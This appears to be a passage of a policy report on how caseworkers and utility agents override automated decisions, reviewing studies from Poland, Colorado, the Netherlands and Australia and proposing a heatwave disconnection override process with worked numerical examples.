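In *How Context Matters* (*Journal of European Social Policy*, 2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations behind automation bias and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers supervise a system. Her mixed-methods study of the Polish tool identifies four types of factor that affect this supervision: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. According to ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), an announcement of a seminar she gave in Vienna, she found that staff relied too much on the software's advice and that all four types of factor limited their ability to oversee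 it.

AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks using the Polish system mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The EDPS used the system as an example in its report on human oversight. According to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), workload, poor training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure weakened the clerks' formal power to override.

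Unclear guidelines and fear probably reinforce each other, because a clerk who can't cite a rule allowing an override has to defend a personal judgment if a supervisor objects. A shortage of programme places may also have discouraged overrides. In 2011, before the tool was introduced, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on any employment programme, so moving someone into a better profile would often have gained them nothing.

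AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer effectively made the decision, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. The offices had the same software and legal power to change its results, so the difference must have come from something else, such as local management or habit.

### Caseworkers discussing a score in Colorado

Child-welfare staff in Douglas County, Colorado, disagreed with their software much more freely. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of abuse or neglect.

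The county had recently introduced a statistical score from 1 to 20 that used 460 pieces of administrative data to predict whether authorities would remove a child from home within two years. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score.

Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, on average. They read the family's history and the new allegation, discussed the case, and opened the score only after they had formed an initial view. What happened next depended on the number:

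- If the score matched their view, they acknowledged it and moved on. Nobody in the transcripts questioned a score that agreed with the team.
- If it fell in the middle of the range, they ignored it. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless.
- If it was surprisingly high or low, they usually explained why the tool was wrong and kept their decision.

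The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which might have made a mid-range score more informative, but the teams discussed only the score.

Staff criticised the tool for relying too heavily on old records, giving too much weight to particular risks such as alcohol, and lacking context. Some of this criticism was sound, since the model did not use the new allegation, and an injury described in it could not raise the score. In four cases, teams justified not investigating by pointing out that the family was already in contact with social workers or that the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor.

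Other explanations were guesses. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the only item in the family's history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Staff had three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the score used. An employee can therefore be right to reject an output even while misidentifying the software's fault.

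Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, both toward more action. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and took the uncertainty about the child's injuries more seriously. Only some teams could see the score, so the rate of change was higher than two in 207, but it was still low.

A statistical test also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but it was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. If two families' scores differed by ten points, the higher-scoring family's odds of being investigated could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher than the other family's.

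Staff in Douglas County had several advantages over the Polish clerks. They learned in training that the score did not require any particular action. They decided as a group, so no one had to defend a disagreement alone, and they formed a view before seeing the score. But one team worried that the score would lead a supervisor to overturn its decision not to investigate. The two services do very different work, so comparing them cannot show which of these conditions mattered most.

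One of Green's suggestions for making oversight more effective is that staff form their own view before seeing the score. In Douglas County, this may have protected staff from automation bias but also made the score almost irrelevant. That would help when the software is wrong, but it would be harmful when the score reflects something the team missed.

### The extra work of disagreeing

Staff who are free to disagree with an algorithm still need time to do so. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports a two-year ethnography of daily work at a child-welfare agency. Caseworkers there had to collect information about families and enter it into algorithms that informed major decisions. When these tools worked badly, they disrupted the agency's administration and made decisions less consistent. Caseworkers then had to do what Saxena and Guha call repair work, fixing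 these problems under the same time limits and organisational pressure as before.

Much of this work may never be counted as overrides. A caseworker who re-enters a family's details until the result makes sense has corrected the system, but the record may show only that she accepted its output.

Saxena and Guha also describe a simple tool that worked better. It supported caseworkers' own decisions within an approach that takes account of the effects of trauma, and it led to better outcomes for families. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly, so the tool alone does not explain the improvement.

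Some organisations may add formal steps to disagreeing with an automated decision. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, software that applies fixed legal rules to help caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They used interviews, surveys and workshops in which participants drew maps of the people and procedures around the software. From these maps they worked out how a safeguard might fail and what harm could follow.

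The study had eight participants: four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office, and two advisers from civil society organisations. None was a caseworker, so its account of the pressure on caseworkers is second-hand. Its claims also rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim about Avola | Basis |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers make the final decision | The city's public register of algorithms |
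| A complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case | An interview with municipal staff |
| The city does not track error rates | The city's own assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights |
| Caseworkers may be too short of time to disagree, and may have to justify it in writing to quality-assurance staff | A possibility raised by a civil society adviser |
| Out-of-date records could lead to a wrong recommendation | A possibility raised by an employee of the ombudsman |
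| A repeated fault could stay hidden because staff handle complaints one by one | The researchers' inference |

The point about written justification is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about Avola, not a finding. It still matters when designing an override process, because even a small extra task can change what a busy employee does. Suppose a caseworker works seven and a half hours a day and spends 15 minutes on each case, finishing 30 cases. If each override takes another 20 minutes to justify, correcting three errors takes an hour, and the caseworker finishes 26. A manager who judges staff by how many cases they close would rate the most careful employee lower.

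Checking overrides can be legitimate, since some will be mistaken or unfair. But when staff have to justify only their disagreements with the software, an employee who accepts a wrong recommendation does less work and attracts less attention than one who corrects it. Quality-assurance staff could reduce this imbalance by also checking a sample of accepted recommendations.

de Troya and colleagues also suggest that caseworkers may trust Avola too much because it "implements the law". A caseworker who would question a statistical prediction may see less reason to question a legal rule. But correct rules produce a wrong answer if a person's recorded address or income is out of date.

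### Fixing one case and reporting a faulty system

Under the arrangements for Avola, a resident's complaint about a refusal may be handled by the caseworker who made the decision. This can work well if the resident brings a new document, but the caseworker may not know that colleagues have received similar complaints. One person's decision can therefore be corrected without stopping a repeated error.

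According to the city's assessment, incident reports go to the company that developed the software. One of the civil society advisers could not tell whether these reports covered residents' cases or were only technical logs. When asked which error measures the city used, the people who completed the assessment wrote that mistakes were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city cannot know that mistakes are marginal without counting them. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. One municipal employee attributed weaknesses in the assessment to a lack of expertise or resources.

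In a heatwave, stopping a fault could help many more households than correcting cases one by one. Suppose a billing fault wrongly disconnects 100 homes a day, and 30 of those customers reach an agent, who reconnects them immediately. After five days, agents have made 150 correct overrides, but 350 homes still have no power. If the first agent's report had led the utility to stop the fault and reverse every disconnection by the end of the second day, 200 homes would have lost power and all would have it back.

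Staff can also report a fault without any result, as happened in Australia with the government scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which used tax records to look for past overpayments of welfare benefits. If a person did not provide details of their earnings, the software could spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even when they had no job. The software then treated the benefits as overpaid.

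The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard evidence from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had worked on the scheme's cases. In 2017 she wrote to the head of her department explaining that the process was raising debts people did not owe. The government kept relying on averaged income until November 2019, when it was facing a legal challenge.

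The Australian scheme continued even though Taylor had recognised the error, understood its cause and told someone with the authority to act. A faster way to pass messages upward would have helped in New Zealand, where staff queries about the winter payments took months to reach senior leaders, but it would not have been enough in Australia.

Letting agents correct individual cases could even delay fixing the system itself. If agents quietly fix the cases that reach them, complaints fall and managers may conclude that the system is working. The repair work that Saxena and Guha describe could have this effect, although their study does not establish that it did.

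### How far to trust these accounts

Staff accounts are good evidence of what people believed and feared, which is sometimes what needs explaining. If Polish clerks thought supervisors would punish them for overriding, that belief could have stopped them even if no supervisor had ever punished anyone. An organisation therefore could not conclude that its staff felt safe just because it found no disciplinary cases in its files.

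The same accounts cannot show how often supervisors penalised clerks for overrides, or how many wrong decisions clerks left in place out of fear. Fear could explain the low override rate in Poland, but so could lack of time, automation bias, or clerks' belief that most profiles were acceptable. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar offices with different rules, or check a sample of the profiles clerks accepted.

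Staff are also poor judges of how accurate software is. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot had almost no relation to how often it was right. So when a Colorado caseworker said that a score lacked context, the remark gave the model's maintainers something useful to investigate, but it did not prove that the score was wrong.

Transcripts capture what people said while they were deciding, so they do not depend on memory as interviews do, but they have other weaknesses. The Colorado teams knew that researchers were recording them and joked about it, though Eiermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that staff censored themselves, since they also chatted about their private lives. The researchers could not follow individuals from one meeting to the next, so a few outspoken people may account for many of the criticisms. The reason someone gives colleagues for rejecting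 a score may also be a justification they came up with after deciding.

The recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, and the county has since updated the tool. Staff may have come to trust the score more with experience, or to ignore it altogether.

These studies are also about benefits, job centres and child welfare in ordinary conditions. They do not describe a utility agent speaking to a customer who is overheating.

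### Reasons to limit staff discretion

Staff discretion can harm the people it is supposed to help, although studies of automated welfare often treat its loss as a harm. Currie and Stewart, in *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, include this loss among their main concerns in analysing ALLEGRO, a German benefits system.

Staff at Polish job centres had a great deal of discretion before profiling software arrived. The law gave priority to groups that made up about 90% of the unemployed, so staff largely chose who received the few available places. The government introduced profiling partly to regain control over these choices. But *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of how staff used the tool, found that they still had to make many judgments about people, with no legal rules to guide them, and that the outcome depended heavily on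 the interaction between clerk and jobseeker.

AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions may have changed to meet the unemployed person's expectations. The clerk may have listened and corrected a mistake, but a confident person who knew which profile to ask for could equally have got a better result than someone who said little. During extreme heat, the same tendency would favour customers who can call repeatedly and argue their case.

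The Colorado transcripts show a milder problem with consistency. Teams looked for faults in the score when it contradicted them and accepted it without question when it agreed, so they could keep their first impression either way. They also relied on their sense of which sources to trust, generally believing healthcare workers and police officers but repeatedly doubting young children and adults in the middle of a divorce. Experience may justify some of these doubts, but a child who is telling the truth has no way to overcome them.

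Managers can also put pressure on staff. If they criticise staff only when an ineligible person gets help, the safest choice is to refuse, whereas criticising them only when someone comes to harm makes it safest to approve everyone. In both cases, staff would be using their discretion to avoid blame, and would give more weight to the last scandal than to the person's circumstances.

The risk is smaller when an override is based on a fact that someone else can check. The Colorado teams that declined to investigate because a family already had a social worker could have confirmed that with a phone call. Another team dismissed a score of 19 in a case of suspected neglect, partly because the child had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces". The team may have been right, but different caseworkers could easily have heard the same detail and opened an investigation.

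## Designing an override channel that meets a deadline

Overrides are easiest to defend when staff can check a fact, but checking takes time. In extreme heat, an organisation has to decide in advance how much time it can allow. It can estimate how soon harm begins, set a maximum correction time, divide that time among the five steps, and then choose among the four arrangements. The example is an electricity company, and its numbers are invented unless a source is cited.

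### From the danger to a deadline

No study gives a safe number of hours without cooling, so the utility has to choose a risk it will accept and work out the deadline from that. Suppose it accepts a 0.5% chance of serious harm to a person it has cut off. At the daily risk of 2% used in the earlier calculations, the risk reaches 0.5% after six hours. At 8%, the figure for urgent cases, it takes 90 minutes. In mild weather, with a daily risk of 0.1%, it takes five days, and an ordinary complaints process may be fast enough. The 0.5% is a moral choice, so a senior manager should set it openly and revise it as evidence improves.

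The clock should start when the power goes off, which the utility's own software records, and not when somebody complains. Six hours could be divided like this:

| Step | Limit | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the cut-off | 60 minutes | A text and an automated call to the customer and a named relative |
| Reaching someone | 90 minutes | A staffed phone line, replies by text, and a list of customers who have not made contact |
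| Recognising the problem | 15 minutes | One screen with the bill, the reason for the cut-off and the local forecast |
| Deciding | 15 minutes | An agent with authority to restore power |
| Restoring | 60 minutes | A remote reconnection command and a technician on call |
| Reserve | 120 minutes | |

The reserve matters because each step's small chance of running late adds up. If each step meets its limit 95% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all five steps meet their limits in only 77% of cases. With the reserve, one step can overrun by two hours without causing a missed deadline.

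This plan cannot meet the 90-minute limit for people in the most danger because the first two steps alone may take 150 minutes. Someone who depends on an oxygen machine needs protection before the cut-off, even if the phone line works well.

### Choosing among the four arrangements

| Arrangement | Speed | People reached | Cost of a mistake | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the exclusion | No gap in service if the reviewer catches the error | Everyone the software proposes to exclude | A missed error goes ahead with a human's approval | A steady number, in proportion to exclusions |
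| Frontline override afterwards | About 4 hours under this plan | People who make contact or whom someone reports | A wrong refusal leaves a person in the heat | Many in a heatwave, few otherwise |
| Provisional relief | About 3.5 hours under this plan | The same people | A few days of service for someone not entitled to it | Few on the day, more for later reviews |
| Automatic hold | Immediate | Everyone in the area who still has the service | Unpaid bills, or a whole district unprotected if the trigger fails | Almost none |

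A utility should start with the hold, because it protects people who would never call and needs almost no staff. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the utility should also reconnect homes in the area that are already without power. Provisional relief can then cover anyone the hold misses. Frontline overrides are still needed to correct the underlying mistake, such as a payment credited to the wrong account. Reviewing disconnections before they happen is most useful after the heat ends, when many would otherwise resume on the same morning.

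A benefits office can use the same combination by suspending payment stops during a heat alert and making a part-payment to anyone whose money has already stopped. An ambulance service has far fewer options because it has no exclusions to suspend, and provisional relief for one patient may take a crew from another. Its main tool is a call-taker's power to raise a patient's priority, with a time limit measured in minutes.

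### Who can start a correction, and with what evidence

Heat can leave a person too confused to ask for help, and Katherine Korman never called. Relatives, neighbours, doctors, paramedics and outreach workers should therefore be able to report an address where someone is without power. An agent can restore service there without telling the caller anything about the account, so privacy is a poor reason to refuse. If a customer has not made contact within 150 minutes of a cut-off on a hot day, the case should go to an agent automatically, even if nobody has reported it.

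Pennsylvania already gives clinicians a similar power in any weather. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Emergency Provisions*, a utility may not cut off a household, or refuse to restore its service, once a doctor, physician assistant or nurse practitioner certifies that someone there is seriously ill or has a condition that losing service would aggravate. The clinician alone determines whether the condition qualifies, so the agent needs no medical knowledge. But the household has to find a clinician, which may be hard on a Saturday night.

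On a dangerous day, a caller's word that someone is at home without power should be enough for provisional relief, because the forecast supplies the rest of the evidence. Staff need a fact they can check, such as a payment reference, to correct an error permanently, but that can come later. Pennsylvania handles medical certificates this way. *52 Pa. Code § 56.112* requires a utility to wait at least three days before cutting off service while a customer obtains a certificate. Under a parallel set of rules in the Code, *Medical certifications*, a clinician can certify the illness orally at first, and the utility may phone to verify the certification or ask for it in writing within seven days.

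### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

The agent who takes the call should be able to restore power alone but should need a second agent's agreement to refuse, because a mistaken refusal can do far more harm than a mistaken restoration. If agents wrongly refuse one genuine request in five, and a second agent judges each refusal independently with the same error rate, only one genuine request in 25 is refused. The second agent also needs a time limit, perhaps ten minutes taken from the reserve.

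That improvement depends on the two people judging independently. The EDPS distinguishes checks in sequence, where the second person reviews the first person's decision, from checks in parallel, where neither knows the other's view. Parallel checks keep the first judgment from influencing the second. A utility could get much of this benefit by hiding the first agent's answer until the second has decided.

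When two people oversee a case, each may also assume that the other is responsible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues found this risk when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). Each case should therefore have one named owner at any moment, including while it waits for a second opinion.

If nobody decides within 15 minutes, the software should restore the power, so that the organisation bears the consequences of its own delay. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, suggest that benefits agencies consider presuming a positive decision when staff cannot review cases in time. Maryland's Medicaid programme has used a similar rule for medicines that need prior authorisation (approval before the insurer pays). Under a Maryland Department of Health policy (2008), the state had to answer each request within 24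 hours. If the request was still unresolved when a patient urgently needed the drug, the programme paid for at least a 72-hour supply.

### Restoring the service, day and night

US pharmacies offer a working model of an override at the counter. Federal law requires Medicaid to make available a 72-hour emergency supply of drugs that need prior authorisation. The Texas Vendor Drug Program's *Emergency Override* tells pharmacists to use their professional judgment to decide whether the patient's health or safety is at risk, and to try in good faith to contact the prescriber. According to Prime Therapeutics' *72-Hour Emergency Supply Available for Pharmacy Prior Authorization Drugs* (2026), the pharmacist enters a single code on the claim to bypass the approval requirement.

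An electricity agent needs an equally simple command that reconnects the meter, blocks further cut-offs while the relief lasts, and sets a date for the review. If the agent can only add a note to the file, the billing software may disconnect the home again the next morning. The meter should send a signal confirming that power is back, and someone should tell the customer, who may need to switch the air conditioner on again. If no confirmation arrives within 20 minutes, a technician should go to the home.

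The agent also needs a way to do this when the main software fails, such as a separate login to the metering system and a daily copy of the customer list. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies be able to switch quickly to a process run entirely by people.

In Pennsylvania, once a utility receives a medical certificate, it must try to restore service the same day and succeed within 24 hours. The Pennsylvania Code's *Restoration of service* also requires it to have employees available or on call for emergencies. The 24-hour limit is four times as long as the one in this example, but the on-call duty is worth copying. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. Small utilities could share a desk, and they could stop disconnecting people on Fridays so that fewer customers need help at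 the weekend.

### Safeguards on the override

Hospitals have long used "break-glass" access for patient records. A clinician can bypass the normal access controls in an emergency but must give a reason, and the system logs the access for later review, as *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* explains. A utility can use the same sequence for overrides. The agent chooses one of about six reasons, such as "heat danger" or "payment not credited", and adds a line if necessary, which takes perhaps 20 seconds.

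Someone who did not make the decision should review every refusal within a day and a sample of restorations within a week. The EDPS warns that sampling may find harm only after it has happened. Sampling can improve the system, but it can't replace the agent for a person in a hot flat.

The expiry of provisional relief should depend on the weather, because a fixed 72-hour limit would run out in the middle of a five-day heatwave. The utility could continue the relief until 48 hours after the alert ends, then give notice and have a person decide what happens next, keeping the power on if the reviewer is late. According to the gas utility National Fuel, Pennsylvania's medical protection lasts up to 30 days at a time and can be renewed, but customers must keep paying their current bills.

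Managers should check both how many overrides staff grant and who gets them. Suppose agents restored power for 160 of 200 callers who spoke English (80%) and for 30 of 50 who needed an interpreter (60%). The gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 35, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A small utility might need several summers of records to detect such a gap. The comparison also leaves out people who never got through, so managers should compare the callers with everyone whose power the software cut off.

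Staff need a written promise that nobody will discipline them for an honest override that turns out to be wrong, provided they recorded a reason. The promise has to bind local managers too. The EDPS reports that some managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It recommends asking why the system and its procedures allowed a failure before blaming the person operating it.

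Staff may not use an override even when the law permits it and the code is simple. *Examination of Why Some Community Pharmacists Do Not Provide 72-Hour Emergency Prescription Drugs* (Shepherd, 2013) found that pharmacists' failure to provide the 72-hour supply was significantly related to not knowing the rules. Other obstacles included doctors they could not reach and the financial risk of dispensing the drug. Texas addresses that risk by paying for the emergency supply in full. A utility could charge any losses to a central budget and have every agent practise the command before summer.

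The last safeguard is an alarm that prompts a repair when staff repeatedly override the software for the same reason. If staff normally record two overrides a day for a particular reason, and these occur at random, seven or more would happen by chance on about one day in 220, so seven in a day is a reasonable threshold. The person responsible for the software should then have one hour to explain the cluster or suspend the rule behind it. In a heatwave the normal number might double to four a day, and false alarms would occur on about one day in nine, but each would only pause disconnections briefly.

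This puts the burden of proof on the system. In New Zealand, staff who queried the stopped winter payments kept hearing that the system was working as intended. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that a sudden fall in overrides deserves investigation. The fall could mean that the software has improved or that staff have given up on overriding it.

### Published proposals and their evidence

*Rethinking the Loop* comes from two US advocacy organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. It draws on existing research and a workshop that included officials, advocates and people who receive benefits. Its most useful advice here is to separate correcting individual decisions from repairing the system. If software regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need, someone with more authority than frontline staff should correct it,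 so that staff do not have to adjust every case. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not establish which oversight techniques work in benefits, so their recommendations are informed judgments.

The EDPS paper is strongest on what organisations wrongly assume: that staff have authority to override, usable tools for doing so, enough time, and a clear idea of when to step in. A manager can check the channel for each of these. The paper also cites experiments on particular measures, such as showing trainees examples of system failures, which reduced automation bias. But a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending found that they were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put their company's interests first. A utility has an interest in collecting payment, so it should write down when agents must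 restore power rather than rely on their sense of fairness.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone stops or changes a single output. In the systemic layer, people look at many cases and redesign the system. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. At a utility, these people could be the agent, the manager responsible for the disconnection software, and a compliance officer. Under this framework, an agent needs a route to the systemic layer, but the framework includes no deadlines. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, which is a better test than the number of overrides. They applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. This showed that people could use the template to find gaps, but it did not measure whether harm fell.

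Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, proposes a rule for humanitarian aid that lets software build a queue for human review but not reject anyone. In an emergency, the queue also needs a deadline. Nowak tested the allocation model on an invented population and has not trained it on real data.

The 30-day exception audit appears in an opinion article, GovInsider's *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, by the AI specialist Roney Lima do Nascimento. Before launching an AI-assisted service, an agency would spend 30 days running it on historical cases, or alongside the existing process without affecting anyone. Staff would measure:

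- how many cases a day go to a human, and how many the reviewers can handle;
- the median wait, and the 90th percentile, which is the wait that one case in ten exceeds;
- the reversal rate, meaning how often reviewers change the automated result;
- the age of the oldest unresolved case.

The agency would then set a limit on how long a case can wait in the queue and a trigger for adding staff, changing the software's confidence threshold or pausing the automation. The article also proposes a "safe-hold" rule that normally pauses harmful consequences until the review takes place.

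| Proposal | What anyone has tested |
|---|---|
| Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban's recommendations | No trial reported |
| EDPS measures | Some individual measures, mostly in other settings |
| Gaube and colleagues' layers | Whether the template was usable in four fields |
| Nowak's rule against automatic rejection | The accompanying model, on synthetic data only |
| GovInsider's audit and safe-hold rule | No trial reported |

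None of these tests involved a utility or benefits office correcting exclusions against a deadline in extreme heat. The pharmacy and Pennsylvania rules are in force, but that does not show how fast they work. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends testing whether staff still notice failures after long use of a system, because habitual reliance can weaken their attention. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An agent's screen should therefore point to the few facts that could change the decision.

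### Making the audit fit a heatwave

The audit's measures are well chosen because an average can hide long waits. In the earlier queue example, with 40 cases a day and capacity for 50, the average wait for a decision was 2.4 hours and the median was 1.7 hours. The 90th percentile was 5.5 hours, which would use nearly all of a six-hour limit before restoration began. The oldest case also matters because, if staff finish 95 requests and never open the other five, waiting times based only on finished cases will look excellent.

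Thirty mild days would still give false reassurance, since the same office fell 43 hours behind during a three-day surge. The agency should also replay its worst recent heatwave, with more requests than usual and some staff absent. The audit's clock starts when software refers a case to a human, so it misses people who never get that far. For an override channel, managers should add three measures:

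- the median and 90th percentile of the whole correction time, from cut-off to restored service;
- the share of excluded people who made contact or whom someone reported;
- the error rate in a random sample of exclusions that nobody challenged.

Few governments collect basic information of this kind. GovInsider cites a 2026 OECD finding that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in government, but only ten report measuring its impact and eight have a feedback or complaint mechanism for it. New Zealand Police, the article's example of success, used central case management and automated routing to cut response times for non-emergency reports from as long as two weeks to four hours. This suggests a visible queue is easier to manage, although the police were not reviewing automated exclusions.

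### One heatwave, from forecast to restored power

In an invented city, the forecast at 6 a.m. on a Tuesday is for highs of 37°C (99°F) from Thursday to Sunday. The utility's fixed-rule software suspends disconnections in every postcode covered by the forecast. Staff find 120 homes in the area already without power. They reconnect 112 remotely by noon, and technicians reconnect the other eight by evening.

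At 10 a.m. on Thursday, the software cuts off 43 homes in a new housing development. Their accounts still list the postcode of the developer's office in a cooler district, so the hold does not cover them. One customer is a 79-year-old woman who lives alone. The utility texts her and her niece, but at 10:20 its phone system fails and stays down until 5 p.m.

| Step | Limit | Time taken | What happens |
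|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | The niece reads the text at 10:40 |
| Reaching someone | 90 minutes | 130 minutes | The niece cannot get through; at 12:50 an agent opens the case from the list of customers who have not made contact |
| Recognising | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | The agent sees that the meter is inside the heat area and the postcode is outside it |
| Deciding | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | The agent restores power without asking a supervisor |
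| Restoring | 60 minutes | 18 minutes | The meter confirms at 1:20 p.m. that power is back |
| Total | 6 hours, with the reserve | 3 hours 20 minutes | |

The phone failure makes the second step 40 minutes late, and the reserve covers the delay. With no calls coming in, the agents can work through the list. One agent texts the niece, who asks a neighbour to knock. The neighbour finds the air conditioner off and turns it on.

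If the utility had waited for the niece to get through, nobody would have opened the case before 5 p.m. Even with an immediate answer and the same half-hour of work, the woman would have been without power for seven and a half hours.

By 1:30 p.m., agents have recorded "wrong location" for seven homes, which sets off the alarm. The manager responsible for the software suspends disconnections across the development. The manager then finds the other 36 homes and has them reconnected together by 2:30 p.m. Each customer still has power two days after the alert ends. Staff then correct the postcodes, offer payment plans and review each account before any new cut-off.

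The rescue depended on the utility using the location of each meter to build its list of silent customers, a choice that is easily missed. If it had used the billing postcode, the mistake that made the hold fail would also have kept all 43 homes off the list.

### Fraud, cost and the erosion of rules

Some callers will lie to get their power back. Suppose 1,000 people ask for relief, 900 of them dishonestly, and each gets five days of electricity at $10 a day. If the utility never recovers the money, the dishonest requests cost it $45,000. If the 100 honest callers would have spent those five days without power, each facing a 2% daily risk of serious harm, the relief prevents nine or ten cases of such harm. Fraud is a stronger objection for cash benefits, so an agency might check identity first and pay one week at a time. A dishonest employee could also restore power for friends, but the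 log would record each case.

A second objection is that extensive rights to human review could overwhelm public services. Martin, Surani and colleagues argue in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* that requirements should vary with the risk of each use of AI, rather than be uniform, so that government can keep functioning. This is a good reason to limit the fast channel to exclusions that can cause serious harm within days, and to let others, such as an appeal over a parking permit, wait. It is also a reason to spend more when the risk is high. If the utility adds four agents around the clock on 12 alert days a year, it needs 1,152 extra hours of work. At $40 an hour, that costs about $46,000, plus training and software.

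The best-supported worry is that overrides will erode the rules, because emergency exceptions can become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, using the same kind of access that hospitals create for emergencies. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinets*, a review of automated medicine cabinets, reports that nurses sometimes used the override for non-urgent drugs and so skipped the pharmacist's check. They did this partly because of queues at the cabinets and confusion about which overrides the hospital allowed.

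An unnecessary reconnection mostly costs money, while an unnecessary override of a medicine cabinet can directly harm a patient. But habitual overrides would still make the utility's rules unpredictable and make real faults hard to spot among routine exceptions. Instead of capping overrides, a utility could require a specific reason for each one, as suggested in the cabinet research. Managers could then find out why staff keep using overrides and fix the cause. If agents override half of a utility's disconnections because payments take two days to appear, the utility should speed up the payment records or wait two days before disconnecting anyone.
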